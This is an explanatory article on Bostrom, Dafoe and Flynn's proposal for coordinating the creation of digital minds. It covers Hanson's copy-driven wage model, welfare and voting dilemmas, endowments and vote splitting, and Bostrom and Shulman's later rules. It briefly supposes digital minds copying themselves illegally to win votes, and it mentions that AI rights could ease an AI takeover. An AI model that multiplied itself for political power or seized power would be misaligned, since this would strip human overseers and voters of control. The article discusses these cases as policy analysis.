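# Population policy for digital minds: the proposal of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn

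## Copied workers and subsistence wages: the idea before 2016

Population policy for digital minds is the proposal that societies coordinate in advance their decisions to create minds that run on computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn in "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach", a chapter first released in 2016 and published in 2020. They offered it as a standard for judging policies rather than as a draft law. The proposal rests on an older economic argument. If an employer can copy a trained worker like a file, the number of workers can grow faster than the rest of the economy, and wages may fall to the cost of running one copy. The economist Robin Hanson developed this argument from 1994 onwards, and by May 2001 Bostrom was circulating a draft on where it might lead.

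### What a digital mind is

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and that may have moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. It could be an AI of any design, but most of the early literature deals with the emulation (or "em", or in older texts "upload"), a hypothetical computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describe one way to make one in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them. Software would rebuild the map of neurons and connections, and a computer would run that map together with a model of how each type of neuron behaves. Nobody would need to know how the brain thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the job to porting a program to a new machine,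 which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

Whether a copied worker would feel anything matters for the ethics but not for the economics, since an employer pays for output. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. This principle doesn't settle whether any computer has conscious experience.

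Given spare hardware, copying a digital mind takes only as long as copying its software. The copy is identical to the original, so it is already adult and trained, nobody has to pay to raise it, and it can start copying itself at once. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say such a population could double in minutes or hours if hardware sets no limit. In practice hardware would set one, and in Hanson's version the population grows only as fast as factories can make machines for it to run on and buyers will pay for them. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

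Emulations can also be run at different speeds. One that runs a thousand times faster than a brain lives through about 17 minutes in each second of clock time. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to the speed, so a firm could buy the same work from one fast mind or many slow ones for about the same money. The number of digital minds is therefore a poor guide to how much work they do.

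Copied workers could also be deleted once they finish a job. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) imagines a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning the plumber splits into a thousand copies, and each copy does a two-hour job. Then all of them end except one, who has the rest of the day off. The survivor remembers a life of leisure, but the copies spent nearly all the hours they lived plumbing.

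### Malthus, and how rich countries got away

The English political economist Thomas Malthus published his argument about population in 1798. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains that when workers earn more, more of their children survive, and the extra workers drive wages back down. Wages settle at subsistence level, the income that just keeps a worker going. For a digital mind, that is roughly the cost of its hardware and power.

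Much of history fits this pattern. According to estimates Hanson gathered for IEEE Spectrum, the farming population and world output both doubled about every 900 years before industry, so income per person barely changed. Output now doubles about every 15 years, much faster than the human population, which would take about 46 years to double even if it grew 1.5% a year.

Bostrom offers two reasons why Malthus has looked wrong for two centuries. People in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support, and humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have at most about one child a year, and that child can't have children for another decade and a half. Bostrom regards the preference for small families as a temporary accident, because human tastes evolved under other conditions and selection has not yet adapted them to contraception. Some groups already want larger families, such as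 the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women have nine children on average. Hanson makes the same point, and adds that such selection is too slow to matter while economies grow as fast as they do now.

Copying removes the biological limit on population growth. It also weakens the limit set by preference, because a mind that wants to be copied many times produces copies that also want this for themselves.

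### Hanson's economics of emulations

Hanson's 1994 article starts with an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay to copy her. The copy would start from scratch, with no claim to the original's job or spouse, and might owe money for its hardware. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. The same reasoning would lead her, and the copy, to accept further offers. Copying therefore continues until contract lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she would accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, although the total number of lawyers rises, and she and her copies make up a large fraction of the profession.

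A few people like this are enough to drive wages down, provided there are too many of them to collude. Hanson thinks selection would gradually push wages toward subsistence, even though hardly anyone today who would make a productive emulation would agree to live at that level. The minds that multiply would be the capable ones willing to work for the least, and lenders would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. He acknowledges some friction, because copies have to learn new jobs, early emulations would lack good bodies, and a large family of near-identical minds may do badly at creative work.

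It makes sense for an employer to run another copy as long as it earns more than its hardware costs. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, of how much copying it would take to push wages down to that cost.

Suppose that output Y depends on the number of workers L, with machines, land and technology all fixed:

Y = c × L^0.7

The exponent is roughly labour's share of income, which IEEE Spectrum puts at about two-thirds in rich countries. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is the derivative:

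w = 0.7 × c × L^(−0.3)

If the wage starts at $30 an hour and a copy's hardware and power cost $2 an hour, the wage has to fall by a factor of 15 to reach subsistence. L must then grow by a factor of 15^(1/0.3), or about 8,300, which is 13 doublings. This takes about a year at one doubling a month. It takes about 600 years at 1.5% a year, the rate of human population growth that Hanson assumes in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Total output meanwhile rises about 550-fold, though each worker ends up earning only enough to cover hardware and power.

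The result is sensitive to the exponent. Hanson's own model counts education and skill as capital and gives raw labour an exponent of only 0.25. With that exponent, 37 times as many workers would be enough, which is a little over five doublings.

The unrealistic part is the word "fixed". An economy growing this fast would also build machines and invent things, both of which make each worker more productive and slow the fall in wages. If capital and labour grew in step, with constant returns to scale, the wage in this example would not fall at all. So crowding cannot carry the whole argument, and in Hanson's formal model it does not have to. He announced the first version of that model in 1998, and it lets every kind of capital grow. Wages fall anyway, because investors can now manufacture labour. No investor will put money into a machine worker that earns less than the same computer would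 earn doing something else, and competition stops it from earning more. The wage therefore settles at the yearly cost of owning the computer:

w = (r + d) × P

Here P is the computer's price, r is the interest rate, and d is the rate at which the price is falling, which is included because the owner loses that much in resale value. If the interest rate is steady, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumes that prices halve every two years, which would take a wage from $30 to $2 in about eight years.

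That is slower than the year in the illustration because the two start from different hardware costs. In the formal model, nobody builds a machine worker until it costs no more than a human. But brain science might delay emulations until the hardware to run them already costs far less than a human wage, and wages would then drop abruptly. Hanson similarly argued in 1994 that a longer delay before uploading would probably make the transition more sudden.

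How humans fare in the model depends on what they own. Under conservative assumptions, the world economy's growth rate rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and people who hold a constant share of its capital see their wealth grow at about the same rate. People who have only their labour to sell may see their wages fall below what a human needs to survive. But if jobs for which customers insist on a human still account for even a twentieth of output, human wages rise with the economy.

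In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the analysis to a whole society. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about a thousand people have become emulations (ems) that compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. In his scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work. The typical em works perhaps twelve hours of its subjective day but need not experience hunger, pain or sickness, because comfort in virtual reality costs almost nothing. A passage reprinted by Econlib states two conditions for the wage prediction: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The law must also allow copying. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the outcome, but he doubts that anyone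 could carry out the necessary surveillance, and he had long preferred taxing copies to forbidding them.

### Bostrom's road to the question

Bostrom adopted the economic argument and drew a darker conclusion. In a 2004 paper, he asks whether evolution, left alone, would go on producing the things that people value. He argues that uploads could double their numbers in days or less, and that no economy would keep up. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them reproduce without limit would "very quickly go bankrupt". Settling space would not prevent this, because a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of the time elapsed, while unchecked copying increases the population exponentially.

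Other outcomes worried Bostrom more than poverty. In one of his scenarios, the fittest workers do nothing but repetitive work, and music, friendship and play die out because they are unprofitable. In another, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nobody in an immensely productive economy is conscious. He and Hanson disagree here more about values than about economics. Hanson thinks that most ems would find it good to be an em, while Bostrom sees no reason to trust that competition will preserve the parts of life that make it good.

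Bostrom's remedy was to change the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising the kinds of mind worth having. But a country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, so he concluded that only a "singleton" could make such a policy last. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code. This is a strong conclusion, and it depends on restraint putting a country at a disadvantage and on nothing else restraining its rivals. Bostrom did not claim that the bad scenarios were the likely ones, and he granted that a singleton might turn into a permanent global tyranny. The 2016 chapter kept the call for coordination.

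*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* makes a much simpler argument about reproduction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky start from two norms that most people in rich countries accept: adults may decide for themselves how many children to have, and society looks after children whose parents cannot or will not. They then consider an upload that wants the largest possible clan. It copies itself, and its copies do the same until they cannot pay for electricity or computer time and the welfare system has to support them. If the clan still grows faster than the economy, the money runs out, and either uploads die or somebody limits their reproduction. One such upload is enough to cause this, without a greedy employer or a long process of selection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that both norms depend on children arriving slowly, and that a society with fast-copying members would have to revise at least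 one of them. That seems right, though the example does not settle which.

In his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, Bostrom listed the Malthusian outcome as one possibility if advanced AI arrives and no single agent takes control. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to that part of the book, quotes his description of the humans in such a world: "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by anti-ageing medicine and other marvels they may not be able to afford. The digital minds might matter more than the humans because there would be so many of them. Employers would find it convenient to make a copy for a task and switch it off afterwards. Bostrom leaves open whether these workers would be happy. Selection might favour minds that love work, and there would be no injuries, but happiness might not make them more productive.

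The guide itself doubts that humans would be poor, arguing that people with some capital should do very well unless someone takes their property or they have a population boom of their own. One reader proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single citizen, with a fixed vote and a basic income that would have to support every copy the citizen made. Copies who wanted to become separate citizens would wait for a place under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. Another reader replied that any scheme works if you assume a power able to enforce it on everyone, and that such a power is again a singleton.

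## The argument of the chapter, 2016 to 2020

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released the first version in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. A desideratum is a desirable property by which people can judge a policy. They revised the paper in 2018. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* compares the two versions and reports a rewritten opening, a longer part on how governments should make decisions, and a name, the "vector field approach", for the method that the first version had only hinted at. The final text appeared in October 2020 in S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of seventeen essays that Symons (2025) reviews in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

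### The vector field method

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that machines far more capable than humans will arrive this century, and ask how this should change what people want from government. They look for changes of emphasis that would make sense from many political starting points, without defending the assumption or a particular political philosophy.

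Suppose someone gives a goal, such as economic equality, a weight of X today. In special circumstances Y, that person should give it a weight of f_Y(X). The function f might add something to X, or it might change which kinds of equality matter. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political outlooks, and each arrow shows which way a person with that outlook should move. A socialist and a libertarian start far apart and may still disagree after each has moved.

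In one of the chapter's examples, the world economy grows to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, so that 5% of output would pay every human $40,000 a year. People who care about poverty, whether a lot or a little, would have more reason to support this payment than they do now, because it would cost so small a share of output.

The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn concede that if every ideology needed its own advice, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table". They also exclude any change that nobody would want everybody to make. If new circumstances gave A more reason to attack B, and B more reason to attack A, then "attack each other more" would fit the pattern, but both would be worse off if both followed it. The remaining criteria are grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn intend them for judging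 the plans of companies and research funders as well as governments, and leave the drafting of plans to later work.

### Minds that nobody notices

The population heading has two criteria. Mind crime prevention means governing advanced AI so that sentient digital minds are mistreated as little as possible. Population policy means coordinating decisions about which new beings to create, with enough foresight to avoid "unwanted Malthusian dynamics and political erosion".

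Mind crime is Bostrom's term for computation that is wrong in itself, whatever its effects on the outside world, for instance because it mistreats sentient minds within it. Bostrom and colleagues give four reasons to expect it. Digital minds are new, and lawmakers are not used to considering their welfare; many people also thought the first laws against cruelty to animals were silly. Digital minds can run unseen inside a processor, with no face or voice to arouse sympathy. It is often unclear what would count as mistreating them, since a stimulus that hurts an animal might not trouble a mind built to interpret it differently. And they may be so cheap to create that many people could cause suffering on a huge scale very quickly.

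Some of this could happen by accident. Developers often generate large numbers of agents while training a system, for example by making half-finished versions compete with each other. Nobody knows how sophisticated such agents can become before some can suffer.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn see a case for population policy even if nobody commits mind crime, meaning cruelty to digital minds. They think fast copying would still upset welfare systems, labour markets and elections.

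### Child support and the income dilemma

The chapter takes up Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that state support for children fails when children can be created as quickly as files can be copied, and recasts it as a choice between two policies.

Suppose the state pays $1,000 a year for the upkeep of each dependent digital mind, and one family line doubles every month. After two and a half years the line has about a billion members, who cost the state a trillion dollars a year. Six months later the annual cost is $69 trillion, not far short of the chapter's figure of $81 trillion for world output in 2017, though hardware might well run out before the money did.

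Bostrom and colleagues conclude that societies would have to either require would-be parents to meet certain conditions before creating a new mind, or accept the risk that vast numbers of minds would receive only the resources they need to keep working, while employers worked them as hard as possible and terminated them once they became unprofitable. Bostrom and colleagues prefer requiring the conditions, especially if the most productive workers turn out to feel little pleasure.

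The child-support argument shows that unlimited support and unlimited copying cannot coexist, but it doesn't show that a society without population controls ends up full of overworked labourers, which is the prospect that makes controls look like the better choice. A dependant who produces nothing is not worth overworking, and when the money runs out, someone switches it off. The overworked labourers come from Hanson's wage model, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn introduce in a footnote while maintaining that unproductive dependants are enough to establish their conclusion.

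The difference also affects who has to act. A country can repair its own child-support system by changing its law, but according to the same footnote, avoiding the Malthusian outcome for productive copies would take global coordination. Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn that places that protect digital workers could lose out to places that don't.

### Paying for a mind in advance

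The chapter's one concrete suggestion about procreation is also in a footnote, where the authors offer it as an example. Before creating a mind, the creator would set aside an endowment large enough to guarantee it an adequate quality of life without further help. If upkeep costs $1,000 a year and investments return 4% after inflation, the sum is:

endowment = upkeep ÷ return = $1,000 ÷ 0.04 = $25,000

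The interest then pays for the mind indefinitely. The size of the endowment depends heavily on the assumptions. At a return of 2%, it doubles to $50,000. A mind that runs ten times as fast costs about ten times as much per calendar year, so it would need $250,000 at the original return. If the cost of upkeep instead halved every two years, about $3,000 would be enough, and the rule would do little to limit the number of minds.

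The authors would also allow occasional "free" offspring, without an endowment, for as long as the world economy keeps growing. The limit is that the population must grow no faster than output, because average income is output divided by population:

growth of average income ≈ growth of output − growth of population

A world of ten billion people and digital minds whose economy grows by 3% a year could add 300 million newcomers in the first year without lowering average income. If the population doubled every year instead, average income would fall to about 1/760 of its starting level after ten years. The allowance protects only the average, so some people could still become poor. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also do not explain who would receive the free places, which would be valuable.

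The endowment rule protects newcomers better than it protects the workers they compete with. Suppose a copy that will work indefinitely needs $1,000 of hardware and power a year. Without the rule, its employer pays this directly. With the rule, the employer sets aside $25,000, and the $1,000 a year in interest it gives up covers the same expenses. The yearly cost is the same, and so is the wage at which making another copy becomes worthwhile. The rule raises that wage only to the extent that an "adequate" life costs more than bare subsistence.

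This assumes that the employer can collect what the copy earns. If the copy keeps its wages, and cannot sign them away in return for being created, almost nobody would make copies for profit and existing workers would be much safer. The footnote leaves this open, though it may matter more than the size of the endowment. Disposable workers raise a similar problem. At $1,000 a year, a copy made for an afternoon costs less than a dollar to run. A rule that gives the copy $25,000 and lets it go on living would end the business of making such copies, but the business would hardly be affected if the creator could delete the copy and take the money back.

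Under the chapter's criteria for allocation, every human alive at the transition should get some share of the benefits, which could include a guaranteed income. In the chapter's example, only humans receive this income, which is $40,000 a year. If digital persons had the same claim to it and anyone could create them, the guaranteed income would fail in the same way as child support. Even the most generous plan in the chapter therefore needs some limit on how fast the number of recipients can grow.

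### Manufacturing voters

The political argument begins with some digital minds getting the vote. Humans might grant it for moral reasons, or a large population of capable minds might have enough influence to win it. If each person has one vote and copies vote like their original, a mind can gain power by copying itself. It could also create voting surrogates, which are cheaper minds that share its preferences by design and are just sophisticated enough to qualify for a vote.

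A voter who doubles once a day becomes 2^28, or 268,435,456, voters in four weeks. If each copy costs $1,000 a year to run, running all of them for election day alone costs about $735 million. The endowment rule, at $25,000 a copy, would raise the bill to $6.7 trillion, but a billion dollars would still buy 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo had described a simpler version of the problem. He imagined a machine that convinced everyone it was self-aware, then cited a US Supreme Court case that treats procreation as a basic civil right. The machine claimed the right to copy itself, and its copies wanted representation in Congress and eventually the vote. Calo asked which right the state should take away. He thought such machines unlikely in the foreseeable future, and used the example to show that scholars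 who wrote about them asked questions that were too narrow.

Bostrom and colleagues add a third option, taking away neither right, which makes the choice a trilemma. A democracy could deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that function and feel just as humans do. It could limit the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote. Or it could let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for voting surrogates. Bostrom and colleagues object that the last option wastes money and politically marginalizes everyone who is poor or unwilling to buy votes.

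Copying oneself to gain votes would cost even less if minds could merge as well as divide, because they would not have to support their copies for long. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", a single person that could split whenever that would win it an election or a larger share of public benefits. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion that the Future of Humanity Institute used to collect suggestions about democracy among emulations, one participant proposed making new copies wait before they could vote. This would stop anyone from multiplying just before an election and merging just after it. It would not stop a clan of copies willing to wait, and some emulations might be built never to diverge from their originals.

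### Two ways to weigh a vote

The chapter describes a more careful version of unequal voting, in which votes are inherited. Today's voters and their existing children would each start with one vote. Anyone who then created a new eligible person, whether a copy, a surrogate or a biological child, would share their voting power with the newcomer. The voter who doubled 28 times would lead a clan of 268 million with one vote between them. Copying would bring no political gain, and slow-growing groups would keep their influence. A participant in *Ideas wanted* had suggested the same rule, and observed that under it "the political landscape only moves when someone changes their mind".

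Vote splitting has drawbacks that the chapter doesn't discuss. If a couple with two children divided their votes evenly, each family member would have half a vote, while each member of a childless couple would keep a full vote. Many parents would find that hard to accept. A company has no vote to share, so a mind that it designs from scratch would inherit none, however human its interests. The rule protects the balance of power among those who have votes when it begins, and someone would have to decide separately whether that balance is fair.

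The other scheme is Hanson's speed-weighted voting, which gives faster minds more votes. It stops anyone from gaining votes cheaply by running many slow copies. It is also arguably fairer, since a government's four-year term lasts forty subjective years for a mind that runs at ten times human speed. Bostrom and colleagues object that it gives extra influence to minds that can afford to run fast or whose jobs require speed. Hanson considers the scheme feasible but thinks it would need intrusive monitoring. He also expects the typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so if votes rose in proportion to speed, a human's vote would count for about a thousandth of a typical emulation's. And because the cost of running a mind also rises roughly in proportion to speed, people could still buy votes by paying for more hardware.

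### Other ways out

The dilemma and the trilemma look complete mainly because "conditions on creating new minds" covers everything from a small fee to a total ban. A society that decided to create no digital persons would be choosing an extreme form of population policy, and the chapter doesn't discuss whether it should. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, treat this as a decision still open to states and AI companies. On their account, an AI could be a person without being sentient if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, but it would most likely acquire these capacities only through deliberate design. If they are right, developers could choose not to make such minds. That would spare democracies the voting problem but wouldn't protect human wages, because an AI that is not a person can still do a person's job and is just as easy to copy.

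Governments could also regulate what kinds of mind people may create without limiting how many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the design of digital minds, along with rights such as owning property and making contracts, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AI to take power. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that someone might build an AI with human-level intelligence and no interest in avoiding treatment that would exploit a human, so even a large population of such workers might include no victims. But someone would still have to pay for their upkeep, so design standards would not solve the child-support problem.

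Hanson had argued in 1994 that uploads should raise total wealth even as wages fell, so that everyone could do better by accepting them or, at worst, by taxing them. A tax on each new copy is a condition on procreation, so it belongs with the controls that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn prefer. A tax on profits lets copying continue and could support the humans who lose their jobs. It could not also support an unlimited number of copies, because revenue per head falls whenever the population grows faster than the economy. A state could run its digital dependants at a thousandth of human speed for roughly a thousandth of the cost, but ten more doublings of their number would cancel the saving.

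### Agreement across politics

Besides a sound argument, the method requires that people with different politics all have reason to move in the same direction, and on incomes it is not clear that they do. A libertarian could accept every step of the argument about child support and conclude that the state should abolish the support and leave copying alone. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make a better world might welcome a vast population on low wages, particularly if Hanson is right that most emulations would be glad to exist. Someone who thinks that digital minds don't matter morally would worry about human wages but not about how employers treat the copies.

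The wording of the criterion hides some of this disagreement. Under it, policymakers should avoid "unwanted" Malthusian dynamics, and people who don't mind a Malthusian world can agree to that without changing their views. The authors write in the main text that an active population policy "may be necessary", but they are firmer in a footnote, where they call the right to unlimited reproduction "hardly defensible" for digital minds.

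The voting argument appeals to a wider range of people because it doesn't depend on a view about which lives are worth living. Whatever someone hopes to get from an election, they are less likely to get it if their opponents can manufacture voters. Copying in self-defence doesn't help, since two factions that both double their numbers have paid for millions of new minds without changing their relative strength. Advising factions to make more voters than their opponents is therefore like advising them to attack each other more, and even those that could afford to do it have a reason to agree on a limit.

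## Bostrom and Shulman's rules for reproduction and voting, 2020 to 2025

The chapter offered a standard for judging policies and only a few examples of rules that might meet it. Bostrom went further in two papers with Carl Shulman, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. In these papers, they propose rules and ask whether the rules would be fair to digital minds. The first, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), was a draft that came out as a book chapter in 2021. In it, they consider how humans could live alongside minds with much stronger claims to money and votes than their own.

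### Why a basic income runs out

People often propose a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, as a remedy for jobs lost to AI. Like the chapter's guaranteed income, it could not last if fast-copying minds had an equal claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom explain that each recipient's payment would shrink as their number grew. It would soon fall below what a human needs to live on, and keep falling towards what a digital mind needs.

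To see how fast this could happen, suppose ten billion humans each receive the chapter's figure of $40,000 a year, for a total of $400 trillion. Suppose also that a human needs $10,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs $1,000. Once 30 billion digital minds share the same fund, everyone gets $10,000. If one digital mind and its copies double in number every month, they reach 30 billion in just under three years. Less than four months later, the stipend falls to $1,000.

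The state could instead value a year of life equally, whoever lives it, and spend each dollar where it buys the most years. This is worse for humans. Because $10,000 buys one human year or ten digital ones, the money would go first to the minds that are cheapest to run, and humans would get whatever was left. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a wider gap, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year.

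Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, replies that fairness requires neither scheme. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that nobody else can claim, and few people call this discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. That seems right, but it would not help for long. If every human gets $10,000 and every digital mind $1,000, the fund runs out at 300 billion digital minds, a little over three months after the equal stipend would have fallen below human subsistence.

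Mathers also finds little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. If they cost the same, people may create them more slowly, but the fund will support far fewer. The difference in cost mainly affects who runs short first.

A further objection concerns the paper's central idea, the "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than any human. Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction among the ways a digital mind could become one. As Mathers points out, this confuses individuals with groups, because a billion minds may together have a huge claim on resources even if none gets more out of a dollar than a human does. The confusion hardly affects population policy, which depends only on the number of minds, but restricting copies gives no protection against a single mind with an enormous claim of its own.

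Shulman and Bostrom see two ways a state could sustain a basic income, separately or together. It could favour humans over digital minds of equal moral status and greater need, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. They are wary of favouring humans, and ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. States already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, on the ground that people owe more to members of their own community. But a digital colleague might belong to that community more than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

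### Newer editions

Copying also makes minds easy to replace. A new human worker takes nine months to be born and years to grow up, but an employer who deletes a digital mind can immediately start the newest edition on the same hardware. If the new edition earns more, competition gives every employer a reason to delete the "obsolete" one. A firm that ran a thousand minds and replaced them all every month would begin and end about 12,000 lives a year, though no more than a thousand minds would exist there at once.

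Shulman and Bostrom suggest several reasons to care about digital minds having short lives. A mind that could have run for centuries loses a great deal if it runs for only a month, and the loss seems unfair when others live much longer. It might therefore have an especially strong claim to money for staying alive, which would raise the cost of the safety net. If death is also bad in itself, rapid turnover causes more deaths per year of life.

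A cap on the number of minds alive at one time would do nothing about this, but requiring a permit for each new mind would help, because every upgrade would use one up. Another remedy is to store the old minds. In their second paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough data on the most advanced current AIs for someone to revive them later, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on this. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) asks what ensures that nobody eventually destroys such backups.

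### Babies from garden debris

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. They expect that societies would soon restrict the practice to keep their welfare systems solvent. Parents might have to post a bond that covered each child's needs, much like the chapter's endowment, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. If people could also duplicate themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. Creators might have to share their votes with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds insofar as such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers.

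Under a bond requirement, anyone rich enough can create as many minds as they like. A permit quota limits the number of minds regardless of what each one costs, but somebody has to decide who gets the permits.

The test rests on two principles. Substrate non-discrimination holds that minds alike in function and experience have equal moral status, a rule that also appears in Bostrom's work with Yudkowsky. Ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence, so a copy made this morning has the same moral status as someone who was born and grew up. Bostrom (2001) stated early versions of both in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, where he also held that creators must make fair provision for their offspring, which is the idea behind the bond.

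Equal status does not require identical treatment. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit from it for longer, without assigning the older patient a lower status. The substrate principle is also weaker than its name suggests. Mathers notes that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

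### Limits that fall on one side

The garden debris story is partly a prediction about what humans would do, and people have accepted many unjust laws. But it also includes a good reason for a limit, since without one nobody's children would have a safety net. The harder problem is that the limits would fall almost entirely on digital minds, because humans have no such reactor.

Whether that is unfair depends on how the rule is written. Suppose the law allows everyone two offspring and demands a bond for each one after that. The limit would barely affect most humans, while a fast-copying mind could reach it in minutes. Yet the law would treat an emulation and a human who each want two children the same, and the owner of a baby reactor would have to post bonds too. A law that banned digital minds from having any offspring would fail the test, because it would deny an emulation even one child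 while allowing a human to have one.

Bostrom and Shulman later go further than this test allows, writing that the ease of copying may call for different rules on reproduction for digital minds and otherwise equivalent biological ones. This doesn't contradict the substrate principle, which concerns only moral status. But if a rule about speed of reproduction would work as well, convenience isn't a good enough reason to treat parents differently because of what they are made of.

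The story also leaves out who makes the law. People with baby reactors would be voting on limits for themselves, whereas humans who write limits for digital minds will seldom be affected by them. If digital minds have little or no say in elections, they cannot repeal those limits. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* treats this kind of exclusion as wrong in itself, at least for minds with capacities like those of human adults.

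Howells-Whitaker and Lazar support the conclusion that different kinds of person may need different rules, but their reasons count against the test. The test depends on humans saying what they would accept if they could split, merge and restore themselves from backups, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans can take up the standpoint of such a person. They also argue that "one person, one vote" assumes that officials can count persons, and that a system able to copy itself and merge again may not contain a definite number of them. Vote splitting handles this problem fairly well, because a clan keeps the same total vote however anyone counts its members.

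### Three reasons to regulate

The *Propositions* began as a draft in 2020, and the 2023 version lists it as due to appear in a journal in 2025. It outlines claims that Bostrom and Shulman say they are not ready to endorse with confidence, and they call it premature to ask governments for regulation. But they give three reasons to regulate reproduction in a future society with many digital minds.

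Two of the concerns also appear in the chapter. Mass-produced voters would undermine one person, one vote, and unlimited copying would exhaust a universal safety net. The third is that companies and states that create minds may lack the affection parents usually feel for a child. Regulators would therefore have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of how others treated them or how they were built.

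The concern about bad lives applies even to a single new mind. The chapter had dealt with cruelty to digital minds under a separate heading, and here it becomes a reason for population policy as well. Preventing bad lives also requires different tools, since a bond that pays for a mind's upkeep cannot help if the mind's design makes it miserable.

To discourage illegal mass copying, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the resulting copies might get less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would remove much of the motive for making them, but it would punish copies for what their creator did, as laws once did by barring children born outside marriage from inheriting. The penalty is less unfair if a mind illegally copied itself, because each copy remembers deciding to do it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities, much as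 a person answers today for what they did last year. The penalty is more unfair to a mind that a political party ordered from a factory, because that mind had no part in the decision.

### The worker who always agrees

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. They also see how copying could defeat this rule. If only one in a million digital workers were willing to work around the clock for bare upkeep, an employer could copy that one, and twenty doublings would produce more than a million willing copies. An official who interviewed them one at a time would find nothing illegal, yet the result could be what Bostrom and Shulman call an "enormous exploited underclass". Hanson had described the same selection for willing workers as a reason for wages to fall. If consent cannot protect these workers, the law has to limit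 how many copies employers make or set a minimum standard for how the copies live.

In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply to an earlier version on the forum LessWrong, Davis (2022) objects that such talk applies human rights to minds whose motives humans choose. People resent servitude because evolution gave them needs of their own, whereas developers select what an AI will want. Davis imagines a political campaign whose propaganda AIs keep posting after the election. Losing their accounts might feel to them like losing air, so debating free speech would miss what was at stake. For Davis, the underlying problem is that the campaign trained them to want something nobody else wants.

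This makes the garden debris test less reliable for reproduction. A limit on copying hurts a mind only as much as that mind wants copies. A mind that developers trained to spread might suffer more under a limit than any childless human, while a mind with no desire for copies might lose nothing. The danger to elections and the safety net is the same in both cases. Davis's objection therefore does not undermine the case for limits, but it gives regulators a reason to look first at which minds people create, which the chapter's criterion also covers. A co-author replied in the comments that the paper was the "wreckage of an abandoned book project", and added that analogy probably works poorly in this area but reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

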